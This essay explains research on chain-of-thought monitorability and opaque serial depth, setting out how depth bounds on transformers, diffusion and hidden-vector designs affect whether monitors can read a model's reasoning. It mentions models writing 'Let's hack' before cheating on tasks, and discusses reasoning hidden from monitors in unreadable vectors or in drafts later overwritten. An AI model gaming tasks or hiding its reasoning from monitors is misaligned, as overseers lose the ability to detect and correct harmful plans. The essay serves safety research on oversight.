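Forecasters have practical reasons to prefer trends to asymptotic bounds. A trend comes with numbers and dates, so others can check it. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that by July 2026 AI systems would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 11 hours, and Naam could compare this with OpenAI's figure of 15 minutes. Past scores also reflect the difficulties researchers have met so far, whether from complexity, data or money. An asymptotic bound has no date and usually doesn't give a level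 of capability at which progress should slow.

Extrapolation also has a serious weakness, because a trend can't reveal an obstacle that hasn't yet affected the data. In the growth equation, the early part of an explosion can look much like the early part of a slower curve. Complexity theory could help if it identified a particular obstacle and the size at which it starts to matter. Gwern argues that this would take a much more detailed analysis, connecting the performance of algorithms to capability on a range of tasks, and then to the resources an AI could obtain and the economic or military results.

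## What do the limits mean for reading a model's reasoning?

The limits on a single pass might make AI systems easier to supervise. If a model cannot do long serial reasoning within one pass, it has to write some of that reasoning down, where people can read it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They recommend monitors, programs that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of harmful intent.

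### Why a model might have to think in writing

The argument has three steps. First, a transformer can continue a serial computation beyond one pass only through the tokens it writes. Second, the most serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably require long planning. Third, a model learns to use words from human writing, so people can normally understand what it writes. Only the first step is based on the transformer's structure and the theorems about it.

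Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. Models often write down reasoning they could have done without a chain. Some models wrote "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. A monitor can catch such cases, but they are weak evidence that models have to write down their plans, because a decision this simple probably doesn't need a chain. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from necessity. The difference matters because further training could weaken a propensity but can't change the depth of a pass, which depends only on the architecture.

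### Measuring opaque serial depth

To use the argument, we need to know how much a model can compute between two points that people can read. The number of layers is a poor measure, because designers disagree about what counts as a layer and some layers involve more steps than others. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses circuit depth instead.

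Their circuits work on numbers of fixed precision. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger one. It can also apply a function made of smooth pieces to a single number. The depth of a network is the length of the longest path in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's size must be polynomial in the number of weights, which rules out a giant table of answers.

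Someone then has to decide which points in the computation are readable. The **opaque serial depth** is the depth of the deepest computation between those points. In an ordinary language model every token is readable, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single pass over the longest text the model accepts.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four nodes each and one output. Each hidden node applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

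- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- The second multiplies four values by weights (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), for a total of 4.
- The output multiplies four values by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), for a total of 3.

The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The true depth is only 1, because the output is a function of a single number and consists of straight pieces, and the rules allow one gate to compute such a function. For large networks, finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable.

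Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google.

| Model | Layers | Bound for a text of T tokens | Bound at the maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

In the 1B model, 22 of the 26 layers attend to at most 512 tokens and have a fixed depth of 169. The other four attend to all T tokens of the text. Each of these four sums over the T tokens twice, once for the softmax total and once for the weighted sum of vectors. Together, these sums give the term 8 log₂ T, so doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps.

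### How depth grows in other designs

In the next table, L is the number of layers, D is the length of the vectors, T is the number of tokens and R is the number of reasoning steps a model performs in hidden vectors. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Design | Readable points | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a written chain | Every token | L(log T + log D) |
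| Recurrent network | Every token | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer that reasons in hidden vectors | Prompt and answer | RL(log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory of unreadable vectors | Prompt and answer | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

If Gemma 3 27B writes a chain of 1,000 tokens, its computation can take up to 11.7 million steps in a row, by the bound above, but the model writes a readable token at least every 11,662 steps. If it passed along 1,000 hidden vectors instead, all 11.7 million steps could be opaque.

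A recurrent network writes readable tokens, but its hidden state also carries information forward that bypasses them. Linear recurrent networks such as Mamba and DeltaNet are less of a concern. Sheffield and colleagues count them as only moderately deeper than transformers, because a much shallower circuit can compute the same function by merging updates.

### A rule for what counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that there is no precise definition. They suggest either testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text, or looking at what training rewarded. Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, turned the second idea into a rule. A point in the computation counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

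1. The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
2. Nobody has since added outputs without such a meaning, such as hidden vectors or invented tokens.
3. Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data.

Training also must not pass corrections back through these points, which it does in models that reason in hidden vectors. Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth.

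By this rule, a chain that becomes garbled during ordinary training still counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues chose this rule so that a company can calculate the figure before it trains a model. A low NLS depth therefore shows that a model has to write often, but people may not be able to understand what it writes.

Their circuits also allow more powerful gates, which can apply any function to two 32-bit numbers. For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

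NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

For Llama 3.1 405B, with 126 layers, vectors of length 16,384 and 128,000 tokens, this comes to 126 × (56 + 17 + 17) = 11,340.

Sheffield and colleagues examined open models that write out a chain of thought, and none had an NLS depth above 17,000. Across open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights used per token, so a model with twice the depth uses about sixteen times as many. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that if training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

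Two recent models are deeper than their number of layers would suggest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a simple normalisation many times in each of its 61 layers, which adds 12,200 steps to one path through the network. Each repetition handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so Sheffield and colleagues regard the added depth as a flaw in their measure. They take the extra depth of Kimi-K3 more seriously, because it comes from recurrent layers that do learned computation.

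They also report that OpenAI's Astra is substantially less monitorable than the company's earlier models. They don't know why, but think greater depth could be part of the reason. OpenAI says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because a doubling would equal more than three years of ordinary scaling at 22% a year.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that AI companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models and have outsiders verify the reports. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including research prototypes. Verifiers might not need to see the architecture if they could interview employees and employees could report false claims to them. Redwood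 Research suggests stating each depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated the same way.

That suggestion is sensible because the absolute numbers vary widely with the method. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues obtained a bound of 1,954, less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that calculates the bound in seconds, but its results are about 28% higher than their own figures for the same models, partly because it misses chances to combine steps.

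### One diffusion model, two depths

People can read only part of what DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google DeepMind, passes from one revision of its text to the next. It writes in blocks of 256 tokens, starting from random tokens and revising the whole block up to 48 times. Each revision passes on a readable draft, along with an unreadable vector for each position that blends the tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

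In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) ran the program on this model and on the ordinary Gemma 4 model it was adapted from.

| Model | Bound on opaque serial depth | Multiple of Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if each revision is readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if only the finished block is readable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

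The largest figure is for all 48 revisions, but DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16. Its depth in normal use may therefore be about a third of that figure, which is still nearly ten times the figure for Gemma 4.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors contain anything that people couldn't read. They kept only the tokens in each vector that the model gave a probability above 3%. Scores on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks did not fall, so the model seems to make little use of the rest. On 800 prompts from real users, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled the final text at or near the same position, even in the first revisions. Most of the information in the vectors is therefore a guess about the final text.

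A reader may still need the drafts as well as the finished text. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it, so the finished text lacked a digit that the calculation had relied on.

Engels and colleagues also found DiffusionGemma about as monitorable as Gemma 4 on tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's output. But the answers spanned many blocks, and each finished block reaches the next as ordinary text, so the tests provide little evidence about reasoning within a block. The researchers add that their argument that the vectors are readable is not conclusive and may depend on how this model was trained.

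Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model because its vectors go beyond the tokens of ordinary text. They expect tools for interpreting hidden vectors to work less well as models grow. The two groups agree on how the model works but disagree on whether evidence about what its vectors contain should count.

### How much depth does a harmful plan need?

An upper bound on depth is the right kind of bound for safety because it can only overstate what a model can do between readable tokens. But to conclude that a model must write down part of a harmful plan, we would also need to know that the plan requires more serial steps than a forward pass provides. Nobody has proved this for any realistic task.

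Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve a standard planning problem in which actions have uncertain results. That is a worst-case result about problems of unlimited size, so it doesn't show that a particular plan takes more than 11,662 steps. Tasks that look serial can also have shortcuts. In the cup game, the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B could in principle merge about a billion shuffles.

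Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection are likely to require it, but other harms are less likely to, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. A system with that much responsibility might do great damage with one simple action. Sheffield and colleagues expect dangerous plans to need repeated revision, with each version building on the last. This judgement about plans is plausible, but it doesn't follow from complexity theory.

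What models can do without a chain of thought is also growing much faster than their depth. A study by Francis Rhys Ward, Dewi Gould and others, which Redwood Research summarised in June 2026, found that the length of the tasks models complete this way has doubled roughly every year. Models are apparently learning to do more with the layers they have, so fewer tasks will require them to write out their reasoning, even if architectures stay the same. Redwood Research therefore suggests that companies could also measure what their models can do without a chain of thought and compare it with the models' overall capability.

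### A necessary chain may still be hard to read

Even when a task requires a chain of thought, the theorems show only that useful information passes through the tokens. The necessity theorem of He and colleagues, for example, implies that a model can't do well on certain tasks if unrelated text replaces its chain, but not that a person could follow the original. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a chain may also leave out reasoning that matters.

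They expect readable chains because models learn from human writing, but later training could weaken this effect. Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't encourage clear reasoning. Training a chain to look good could make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Neither change would affect the model's NLS depth. But opaque serial depth, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it, would rise sharply if the chain stopped being readable, because the computation between readable points would then run through many passes.

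Researchers can directly test whether a model's reasoning is legible by rewording it without changing its meaning. If performance drops, the model may have relied on something in the original wording that people don't see. Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that performance may also drop because the model isn't used to the new style. They describe an experiment that first gave the model light training to reduce this problem. Sheffield and colleagues cite a related result from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which training a base model on reworded reasoning from a more advanced model improved its performance about as much as training on the original reasoning.
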